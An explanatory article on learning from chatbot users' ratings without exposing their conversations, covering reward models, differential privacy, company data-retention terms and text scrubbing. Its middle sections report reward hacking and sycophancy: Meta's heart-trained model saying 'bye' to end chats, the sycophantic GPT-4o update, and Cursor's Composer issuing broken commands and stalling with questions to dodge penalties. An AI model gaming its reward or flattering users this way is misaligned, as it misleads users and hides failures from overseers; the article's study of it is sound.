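# Training AI models on users' ratings without exposing their conversations

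## What does it mean to learn privately from users' ratings?

Most chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. Companies use these ratings to train later models to give more of the kinds of replies people liked and fewer of the kinds they disliked. A rating reveals very little by itself, but interpreting it requires the reply it judges and the conversation before it, which may include a medical history, a draft contract or an account of a quarrel at home. Learning privately from ratings means training on them while limiting what other people can find out about the users who gave them and what those users wrote. How well this works depends a good deal on who those other people are.

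### What a rated reply contains

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular blood-pressure drug and rates the answer thumbs-down. The resulting record contains the conversation so far, the reply, the rating, an account identifier and the time. The rating is one bit of information, but the rest of the record can run to thousands of words. Some services attach more. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for business customers of the chatbot Claude, the company responds to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down by storing the entire related conversation, with any custom styles and model settings, for up to five years. Anthropic removes the link to user and customer IDs before it uses the material.

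To train on such records, a developer usually starts with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a reply. In the standard setup, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, lay out, each training example consists of a prompt s, two replies a₀ and a₁, and a label for the one a person preferred. The reward model r gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores sets the predicted chance that the person prefers a₁:

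P(a₁ preferred) = σ(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by three has a 95% chance. Training gradually adjusts the reward model's parameters to give people's actual choices the highest possible probability. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply rather than comparing two, but the developer can use the same curve for the chance that a reply earns a thumbs-up. The chatbot then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

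The score depends on the text of the prompt, s, and the text of the reply, a. A developer who has only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can count them to choose between two versions of a chatbot. But training a model to give good answers about ibuprofen, for example, also requires the text of the conversations.

### How a conversation can get out

The plainest way a conversation can be exposed is for somebody to read it. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked internal documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and critique the replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

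Hiding usernames gives limited protection, because other details can still identify people. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft of guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalized in March 2025, describes a case from 1997. The researcher Latanya Sweeney matched medical records without names to public voter rolls by gender, zip code and birth date, and identified the governor of Massachusetts. She found that those three facts single out 87% of the US population. A long chat about someone's job, town and illness may well contain more than three such facts, worded in ways that simple filters miss.

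Outsiders can also obtain whatever a company stores. In October 2026 the research outlet Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that more than 144,000 of them were chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that anyone with bad intentions accessed the files.

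Parties to a lawsuit can obtain the same data lawfully, through a court order. In the copyright suit that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. As ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported, Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the conversations that involved the plaintiffs and produce only those, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order over OpenAI's objection that it would invade users' privacy. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, explains that the court considered the logs relevant and thought that anonymizing them under a protective order adequately addressed the privacy concern. OpenAI says in its account of the lawsuit that it fought the demand and then complied. In March 2026 Wang ordered the production of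 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Anonymity is not guaranteed either. In a separate set of lawsuits, over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a federal judge refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). None of these episodes was about ratings, but clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can cause a conversation to be stored for years, during which a leak or court order could expose it.

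A trained model can also leak conversations, even if nobody opens the database. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and the 88 million logs in the copyright case date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from doing this with protected books and news articles. A model is less likely to reproduce a chat that appears once in its training data than an article copied all over the web, but the mechanism is the same. A chatbot trained directly on highly rated conversations could repeat them, but a reward model can't because it only outputs a score.

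The subtlest exposure is membership inference. An attacker who already has a certain text, or a good guess at it, looks for signs that the model was trained on it, such as a higher probability than the model gives comparable text. If the attack succeeds, the attacker learns only that the text was in the training set. That is close to harmless if the set contains all chats ever held, but it reveals something about the person if the set contains only complaints about a mental-health chatbot.

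Developers can protect users' data in broadly three ways. They can use access controls to limit who may open the stored data and how long it is kept. They can add noise on the device, so that a phone or browser randomly alters the information before sending it. Or they can add noise in training, where the developer holds the true data and adds randomness while fitting the model.

| Exposure | Access controls and deletion | Noise on the device, added to the rating | Noise in training |
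|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or contractors read the record | Reduce it | Hides the rating, leaves the text readable | No effect |
| Someone breaches the store | Reduce it | Hides the rating, leaves the text readable | No effect |
| A court demands the data | Help only if the company no longer holds the data | Hides the rating, leaves the text readable | No effect |
| The model repeats the conversation | No effect | No effect | Limits it |
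| Someone infers that the data was used | No effect | Hides the rating, not the presence of the text | Limits it |

The gap in the middle column reflects the main difficulty of the subject. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is easy to randomize, but it is much harder to randomize a paragraph about a drug interaction so that it hides who wrote it and a model can still learn from it.

### Differential privacy

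Both kinds of noise come with the same yardstick. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the intuition: if an observer cannot reliably tell whether a particular person's data went into a computation, the computation reveals little about that person in particular. Formally, take two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and a randomized procedure M that turns a dataset into an output, such as a statistic or a trained model. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of outputs S,

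Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon), or privacy budget, sets the limit. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, so the output can't depend on anyone's data and is useless. As ε grows, the procedure needs less noise but provides less privacy.

If someone already suspects that a certain user gave a thumbs-up, DP ensures that seeing the output can multiply their odds that the user did by at most e^ε. Because ε is an exponent, raising it from 4 to 8 makes that limit about 55 times larger, which is easy to miss when comparing the two values.

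| ε | e^ε | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

When epsilon is 0.1, the observer learns almost nothing. At 1, the output can give a real hint, but not nearly enough to settle the question. At 4, a guess with a 50% chance of being right can become nearly certain, and at 8, even an unlikely guess can.

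These are upper bounds, and actual attacks often fall well short of them. Near and Darais report a rough consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, while many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Experiments have shown that values toward the upper end do not always protect people in practice, although in some settings they may. So a model trained at ε = 8 might be quite safe, but someone would have to test it, because the formula doesn't prove it.

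Much work on private training uses a looser version with a second parameter, δ (delta), added to the right-hand side of the inequality. Delta has to be very small. Near and Darais point out that with n people in the data, a δ slightly above 1/n would permit a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record.

DP is also not meant to prevent guesses about a person based on patterns across many users. If a model learns from many ratings that people who ask legal questions dislike long disclaimers, anyone can guess that a particular lawyer dislikes them too. The guess would be just as good if that lawyer had never rated anything, so it is not a breach under DP.

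### Randomized response, worked through

The simplest procedure that satisfies the definition is randomized response, which predates it. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. *Local Differential Privacy* (Bebensee, 2019) describes a version with two coin tosses. The respondent tosses a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second toss decides whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The answer is therefore true three times in four, but a "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is "yes".

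Now suppose 1,000 users read the same reply and 600 of them like it. Each user's device sends the true rating with probability 0.75 and the opposite rating with probability 0.25. Of the 600 who liked the reply, about 450 report a like. Of the 400 who did not, about 100 report a like. The developer receives about 550 likes, a share of 0.55, which is below the true share of 0.60.

The developer knows the flipping rate, though, and can undo its effect on the total. If the true share is t, the expected share of reported likes is 0.75t + 0.25(1 − t), or 0.25 + 0.5t. Solving for t gives

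t = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.6

which is the right answer, reached without anyone learning which 600 users they were.

A user who liked the reply is three times as likely to report a like as a user who did not (0.75 against 0.25). The same ratio holds for a reported dislike. The privacy parameter ε is therefore given by e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who started at even odds and saw a reported like would be 75% sure that the user liked the reply.

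The noise makes the estimate less accurate. The reported share of 0.55 has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), about 1.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles it to about 3. The estimate will usually land between 57% and 63%. With honest reports, the standard error would have been about 1.5 points. Since error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, the developer needs about four times as many people to match the accuracy it would have had without the noise.

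### Who adds the noise

Randomized response is an example of local DP (LDP), in which each device adds noise before it sends anything. The definition is almost the same as before, but it compares two possible answers from one person instead of two datasets. For any true values v and v′ and any report y, the probability of sending y under v is at most e^ε times its probability under v′. The collector never holds the true value, so a curious employee, a thief or a court can find only the noisy one.

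In central DP, each user sends their true rating to a trusted party, which adds noise to whatever it computes or trains. This needs far less noise than local DP. In the example, at the same ε = ln 3, the trusted party can add a single random number to the total of 600 likes, which typically changes it by about 1.3. Randomized response throws the same total off by about 27. With a million users, the central error stays at 1.3, while the local error grows to nearly 900. In general, according to Bebensee, the error of a central count is on the order of 1/ε regardless of the number of users, while the error of a local count with n users is at least on the order of √n/ε.

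But 900 is less than 0.1% of a million users, which is why Google, Apple and Microsoft could use local DP to collect usage statistics from very large numbers of devices. It works for common events but is imprecise for rare ones. Near and Darais add that developers typically do not use the local model for more complex jobs such as machine learning, which suggests that training a reward model this way may be difficult.

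Central DP achieves its accuracy by requiring users to trust that the party holding the data will not look at it, share it or suffer a break-in. Near and Darais note that a breach that leaks the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee. Project Lily, the 302.ai bucket and the order for 20 million logs make that trust hard to take for granted. Central DP can make a trained model safe to release while leaving the rated conversations as exposed as they were when they arrived.

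### Repeated ratings and the unit of protection

People rate more than once, and their privacy losses add up, a rule called composition. Ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. This sum is a worst case, and methods that use a δ can often prove a smaller total over many steps, but the total still grows with each analysis.

When a device repeatedly reports the same rating with fresh noise, the noise averages out and privacy weakens. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in the Microsoft paper *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, note that T independent reports at ε each can weaken the guarantee to a factor of e^(Tε). Suppose a device sends five noisy answers about the same reply at ε = ln 3, and all five are likes. That result is 3⁵ = 243 times as probable from a user who liked the reply as from one who did not, so an observer who began at even odds is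 now 99.6% sure that the user liked it.

An ε therefore means little until one knows what it covers. The definition refers to two datasets that differ in "one person's data", which a developer can interpret in several ways. For example, a user might have given a thumbs-down to forty replies about personal debt across ten conversations.

- If the unit is one rating, DP hides whether any particular thumb pointed up or down. The pattern across forty of them can still show through.
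- If the unit is one conversation, DP hides everything in any single chat. It does not hide that the user keeps returning to the subject.
- If the unit is one user, DP hides the whole history, including whether this person ever rated anything.

Near and Darais recommend the user as the default unit of privacy and consider the choice of unit in many ways more important than ε. A system with ε = 1 for each rating may protect someone who sends many ratings less than a system with ε = 4 for everything that person ever sends.

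User-level protection greatly reduces accuracy when noise is added to each rating. To keep a user's total privacy budget at ε across m ratings, randomized response can allot only ε/m to each one. With a total of 1 and 20 ratings, each device would report the true rating 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Zhang and colleagues show that the estimate therefore gets worse as each user contributes more ratings, even though more data should improve it. A developer can instead cap the number of ratings it accepts from each person and discard the rest.

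The unit also specifies which part of the record is protected. Label DP protects the rating but treats the prompt and the replies as already known, so even a strong guarantee allows a contractor to read the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues adopt it, reasoning that prompts in this kind of training come from existing collections that count as public. That is reasonable for paid annotators who work through a prepared list of questions. It does not fit a chatbot's own users, who wrote the prompts themselves and would mostly worry far more about exposing those than their ratings.

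Even user-level DP over the full text does not fully protect the people users write about. If a dozen colleagues each complain to a chatbot about the same manager, the manager appears in twelve users' data without having contributed any of it. Near and Darais see this as a general problem with text, where it is often unclear what data belongs to whom, and they know of no clean way to decide.

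## What can a developer learn from ratings, and how much of the conversation does it need?

Developers count ratings to find out which version of a chatbot people prefer, and train on them to make the next version more popular. Only training requires the text of the conversations, and it often also requires many unrated conversations.

### Counting hearts

To compare two versions, a developer usually runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. Each record then needs to include only the version and the reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Meta, whose AI assistant lets people leave a heart on a reply. About 0.1% of replies get one.

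Each version in the test answered about a million prompts, so the existing version would have earned about 1,000 hearts. A version that Meta had trained to attract hearts earned 9.7% more, or about 1,097. The standard error of the difference between two such counts is about 46 hearts (the square root of their sum), so a gap of 97 is a little over two standard errors and probably real. A more heavily trained version earned 28% more, which is far too large a gain to be chance. But this calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one user can leave a dozen hearts, so the smaller gain is less certain than the calculation suggests.

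Hearts are so rare that Meta needed about a million prompts per version to detect a 10% improvement. It would need many more if users' devices added noise to the ratings.

### Training on hearts

Meta could have learned all of that from two columns of data. To build the versions that earned more hearts, it needed the conversations.

Han and colleagues first chose hearts as their signal. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

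It then assembled a million training examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. An ordinary sample of that size would hold only about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised their share to 10%. The other 900,000 examples were labeled 0, which does not mean that users disliked those replies, since users rarely leave hearts. A rule that let Meta use only replies with hearts would have removed all 900,000, leaving no other replies for comparison.

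A thumbs-down at least gives the developer a real negative example. Single ratings may also be nearly as useful as the side-by-side comparisons that paid annotators make. The team took a public set of comparisons and kept only one reply from each pair, labeled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs.

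Meta's reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a user will give a reply a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores were more reliable. Meta ran ten past versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and the versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes it had measured in how often users gave hearts in live use. That correlation rests on only ten versions. Because Meta had not trained any of them to earn hearts, the result is a good reason to screen new versions with P[Love] but a weaker reason to train on it.

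The team trained on it anyway, using three rewards for a 70-billion-parameter model: helpfulness weighted at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models built on annotators' judgments.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
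| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell by about 5% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety violations rose by more than 10% at both. Han and colleagues describe this as maintaining helpfulness and safety, which seems generous for the higher weight.

The heavily trained version began to end conversations that were not over, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people tend to leave a heart as a conversation closes. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive a heart. When a user typed gibberish, this version said goodbye at every turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

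The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and P[Love] distinguished poorly between true and false answers. Users seem to give hearts mainly for tone. Han and colleagues learned this by reading replies; judged by the heart count alone, the result would have looked like a clear success.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

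According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favor agreeable replies. The account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

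Counting users' reactions also failed to reveal the problem. Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. An A/B test that measures approval is unlikely to expose a model that has learned to seek approval, however many people take part.

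Later experiments support the idea that people penalize candor. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several personas and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or work on emails with one of them. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the model for a different answer. The persona told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6%, and an extreme flatterer 8.7%. The human participants found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flatterers above the unmodified model, which was already fairly agreeable.

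In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those participants were more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Real ratings show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to do so had higher thumbs-up rates than average.

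### Feedback without a button

Since so few people press a rating button, developers also infer judgments from what users do next, such as rephrasing a request, keeping a suggested edit or leaving. This implicit feedback is plentiful, but users never decide to send it. In a chat, it is usually the user's next message, so a developer who discards the text usually loses the feedback too.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses. The company collects billions of tokens from live use, converts the responses into rewards, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

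Composer also found loopholes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second behavior when the rate of edits dropped, and a developer can track that rate without reading anyone's code.

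Most follow-up messages in ordinary chats give no feedback on the previous reply. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 such messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and found that about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The team still extracted 186,000 usable examples and trained a reward model on them. On a test designed so that superficial cues such as length don't help, the model picked the better reply 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. On an older, easier test, it scored about nine points below the best model.

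Two of their other results bear on privacy. First, with the amount of data held constant, examples from ten times as many users produced a better model, so limiting how much each person contributes may do little harm. Second, training relied on corrections that nobody could have made from the ratings alone. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct 572 such examples. Without those corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with them.

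Praise also needs checking, because some users praise a chatbot for going along with harmful requests, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. When they trained models only on whether feedback was positive or negative, the results were mixed. One model's score on a set of short questions did not change, while its score on harder ones fell from 26.0 to 21.3. They then used the content of complaints to write better replies. Training on those replies helped with the short questions in most cases but hurt with the harder ones.

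Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think this kind of result understates the value of the feedback. They had models revise replies that real users had criticized. A large model resolved the complaint 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not; a small model did so 53% and 26% of the time. AI judges, which researchers commonly use to score such experiments, often preferred the revision that did not fix the problem.

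The comparison is biased toward revisions written with knowledge of the complaint, because success meant addressing it. Human reviewers also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on real conversations. Even so, the gaps are large, and a thumbs-down alone contains none of the information that produced them.

Even a user's words can mislead if the user does not know whether the task succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small models that learn overnight from the day's work, a design that could keep conversations on a user's device. In one set of customer-service tasks, where the simulated customers could not see the outcome, 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for.

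### Who rates

People who give a rating tend to be delighted or, more often, annoyed, while those who got an adequate answer mostly don't rate it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings were 34% positive, although an estimated 83% of its replies were satisfactory.

A moderate difference in how often users rate good and bad replies can produce a gap of that size. Suppose 83,000 of 100,000 replies are good. If users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good replies and a thumbs-down to 9.5% of the others, the developer receives 830 thumbs-up and 1,615 thumbs-down, so only 34% of the ratings are positive.

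This matters less in an A/B test because the same skew affects both versions, so the comparison can still be sound. The comparison becomes unreliable when a new version changes who rates or when they rate, as Meta's farewells probably did.

A model trained directly on ratings learns their skew. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favored long answers over useful questions. Many thumbs-up also come at the end of a chat, when users are saying thanks or good night. The models' predictions reflected how happy the user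 had sounded earlier instead of the quality of the latest reply. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs by topic, for example between romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict reactions fairly well just by recognizing the topic.

Implicit signals have the same weakness. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it.

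Nie and colleagues kept paid annotators' preferences as the main reward and used the predicted reactions only to help choose among candidate replies. That gave them a less biased signal, but it also meant that more people read users' conversations, because the annotators worked partly from real ones, which Meta had first filtered for identifying details.

### Keeping the rating without the text

A developer that keeps only the rating and the model version can still run every A/B test described above. It can learn that people dislike a new version, but not what they dislike about it.

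A coarse topic label, which software on the user's device could assign, recovers some of this. Suppose that 80% of chats are about coding and 20% are about relationships, and that 90% of the coding replies and 60% of the relationship replies are good. Overall, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%, of replies are good. If people rate relationship advice ten times as often as coding help, the raw average of the ratings is 69%. A developer who knows how common each topic is can weight each topic's average rating by its share of chats and recover the 84%.

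That corrects the skew between topics but not the skew within each topic. For each topic, the developer sees the share of replies with a thumbs-up and the share with a thumbs-down. These shares depend on three unknowns: the true quality, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. Many combinations of the three fit the same shares equally well. In simulations, Morandi and Viswanathan came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality when they supplied rough estimates of how often each group rates, and missed by 22 to 33 points when they did not.

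The topic label is nearly useless for training. A chatbot learns to favor the higher-scoring replies among those it could give to a prompt. Those replies all belong to the same topic, so a reward model given only the topic scores them all the same, and the chatbot has nothing to learn from. The label does, however, preserve the shortcut that Nie and colleagues were trying to keep out of their reward models.

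It is less clear how much of the text a reward model needs. Han and colleagues gave P[Love] up to ten turns but did not report how it performs with fewer. Nie and colleagues had trouble with earlier turns, which suggests that more history is not always better. A reward model seems to need at least the reply and enough of the prompt to judge it.

A developer that can't read the conversations could still use topic counts to decide where to spend money. If medication questions get many thumbs-down, it can write its own medication questions, pay people to judge the answers and train on those. This will probably work somewhat less well than training on users' real questions. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from recent users and on prompts from users of older versions, and training on the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user. Questions the developer writes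 itself are likely to differ even more from what people currently ask.

The ability to check what the ratings reward would be harder to replace. A developer could have each device report how often replies contain the word "bye," but only after somebody had thought to look for that word.

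## What happens to a conversation today when its user rates a reply?

A chatbot company already has the conversation when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because its servers generated the replies. The click changes how long the company may keep the text and what it may do with it. A rating can allow OpenAI and Anthropic to train on a conversation they would otherwise have excluded.

### What the terms allow

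Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). ChatGPT is one of them, though its users can opt out. But in the June 2026 version of its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI tells users that if they send feedback after opting out, it may train on the entire conversation. If someone who had opted out discussed a divorce with ChatGPT for an hour, then gave a thumbs-down to a reply near the end because it got a date wrong, OpenAI could therefore train on the whole discussion.

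OpenAI's main website has a page with the same title as the help page, updated on March 13, 2026, that explains the opt-out but not the exception for ratings. The leaflet *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2025) describes using feedback from "users whose data control settings allow model improvements," which suggests that opting out covers ratings too. The help page is the newest and most specific of the three, so it is safest to assume that a rating overrides the opt-out. This does not settle whether rating a reply counts as valid consent under European law.

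When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic trains on consumers' chats if they allow it in their settings, but the consumer page makes no exception for rated conversations from people who have turned training off. The storage rule appears to be stable, since Anthropic described it in nearly the same words to consumers in December 2025 and to business customers in August 2026.

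According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes an ordinary chat from its storage systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. It keeps the data attached to a rating for five years and lists no exception for rated chats that the user later deletes. Rating a reply makes the most difference for users who turned training off, since Anthropic may keep the chats of users who allow training for up to five years anyway, in de-identified form.

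Google keeps ratings of its Gemini chatbot for up to three years, along with the conversations they came from, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Users can turn off the Keep Activity setting to stop Google from improving its AI models with their chats. But Google still uses those chats to respond to users and to protect itself and the public, with some help from human reviewers, according to the May 5, 2026 version of its Gemini privacy guide. Gemini's settings also don't control whether Google turns chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

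| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | While Keep Activity is on |
| Text kept with a rating | Entire conversation | Entire conversation, with custom styles and preferences | The conversation it came from |
| Storage of rated conversations | No period given on the help page | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
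| Removal of the link to the account | Before training | Before use | Before human review |
| People who may read chats | Contractors | Human reviewers | Staff and outside reviewers |
| Business accounts | No training unless the customer opts in | No training by default, but a rating permits it | Administrator controls the activity settings |

Business customers start with more protection, but ratings can weaken it. One employee's thumbs-down can allow Anthropic to train on a work conversation, although the owner of a company account can turn the rating buttons off. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can opt in to training in several ways, including by sending feedback in the Playground, a tool for trying out the models. Google warns people with work or school accounts that they may not be able to see how long it keeps their chats.

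Microsoft lets consumers opt out of training at any time and stores their conversations with its chatbot Copilot for 18 months by default. For the business version of Copilot, Microsoft may use customers' optional feedback to improve the product.

Companies can also keep chats for longer than usual. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven. It may keep any chat for as long as the law requires. OpenAI states on its help page that recent legal developments may affect how long it retains data. Longer storage means a court can demand more chats, as in the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs.

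### Reasons for taking the whole conversation

Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) gives the usual reason for training on consumers' data, which is that real interactions are more varied than other training material. For example, Copilot can learn slang and local references from them. OpenAI likewise says that exposure to real-world problems makes its models more accurate and safer. Microsoft also wants its models to learn from "an aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections." That wording suggests totals, which would expose very little but could not train a reward model.

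These are good reasons to collect some text, but they don't explain why a rating should release the entire conversation. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page gives a reason. Meta trained its model for predicting users' heart reactions on at most ten turns per conversation. If someone asks about a rash in the morning and a spreadsheet formula in the same chat that afternoon, rating the reply about the formula also releases the messages about the rash. Earlier messages sometimes matter, such as when a user mentions an allergy an hour before asking for a recipe. A company could handle such cases by keeping the last few messages by default and letting the user add more.

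### Removing the account name

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cut the link between a conversation and the account at some stage. This protects people because a thief who stole only de-linked conversations would not get their account details. In March 2023, a ChatGPT bug may have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, according to IAPP's *OpenAI bug exposed ChatGPT user data* (2023), a notice from an association of privacy professionals. Some users may also have seen other people's names and email addresses.

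The thief would still get whatever people had typed. Suppose the user who asked about ibuprofen had written: "I'm Dana Reyes. I teach Latin at Harlow High and coach the fencing team. I've had a kidney transplant and take lisinopril for my blood pressure." Removing the account ID would leave all of this in place. Even if the name were removed too, anyone at the school could identify the Latin teacher who coaches fencing and learn about the transplant, which Dana would probably not want them to know about.

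De-linking also makes a conversation harder to withdraw. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, and according to Notebookcheck, this is why deleting one's history does not remove the reviewed copies. Google can keep those copies for up to three years.

### What automated scrubbing catches

To mask names in the text, OpenAI uses a version of Privacy Filter, a small language model that finds personal details and replaces them with placeholders. OpenAI released the model in April 2026, and the announcement included an example of a business email about a product launch. The filter masked the sender's and recipient's names, an email address, a phone number and a file number. It also masked the launch date, which identifies nobody and which a reader would need to understand the message.

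According to OpenAI's (2026) technical description, the model is designed to detect eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for employers, jobs or illnesses. If it worked perfectly, it would remove the name from Dana Reyes's message and might treat the school as an address, but it would leave the mentions of Latin, fencing and the transplant.

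A developer could train a filter to remove mentions of illnesses too. But doctors usually tell transplant patients to avoid ibuprofen because it can damage the kidney, so the chatbot's answer in this conversation can't be judged without knowing about the transplant. If the filter removed that detail, a reward model could not learn why the user gave a thumbs-down.

The filter's success at finding the details it does look for depends heavily on the text. The table shows the share of identifying material that the public version found in OpenAI's tests.

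| Test | Share found |
|---|---|
| Artificial examples in six European languages | 98% |
| Medical and legal questions | 80% |
| Medical and legal questions, after extra training on similar text | 96% |
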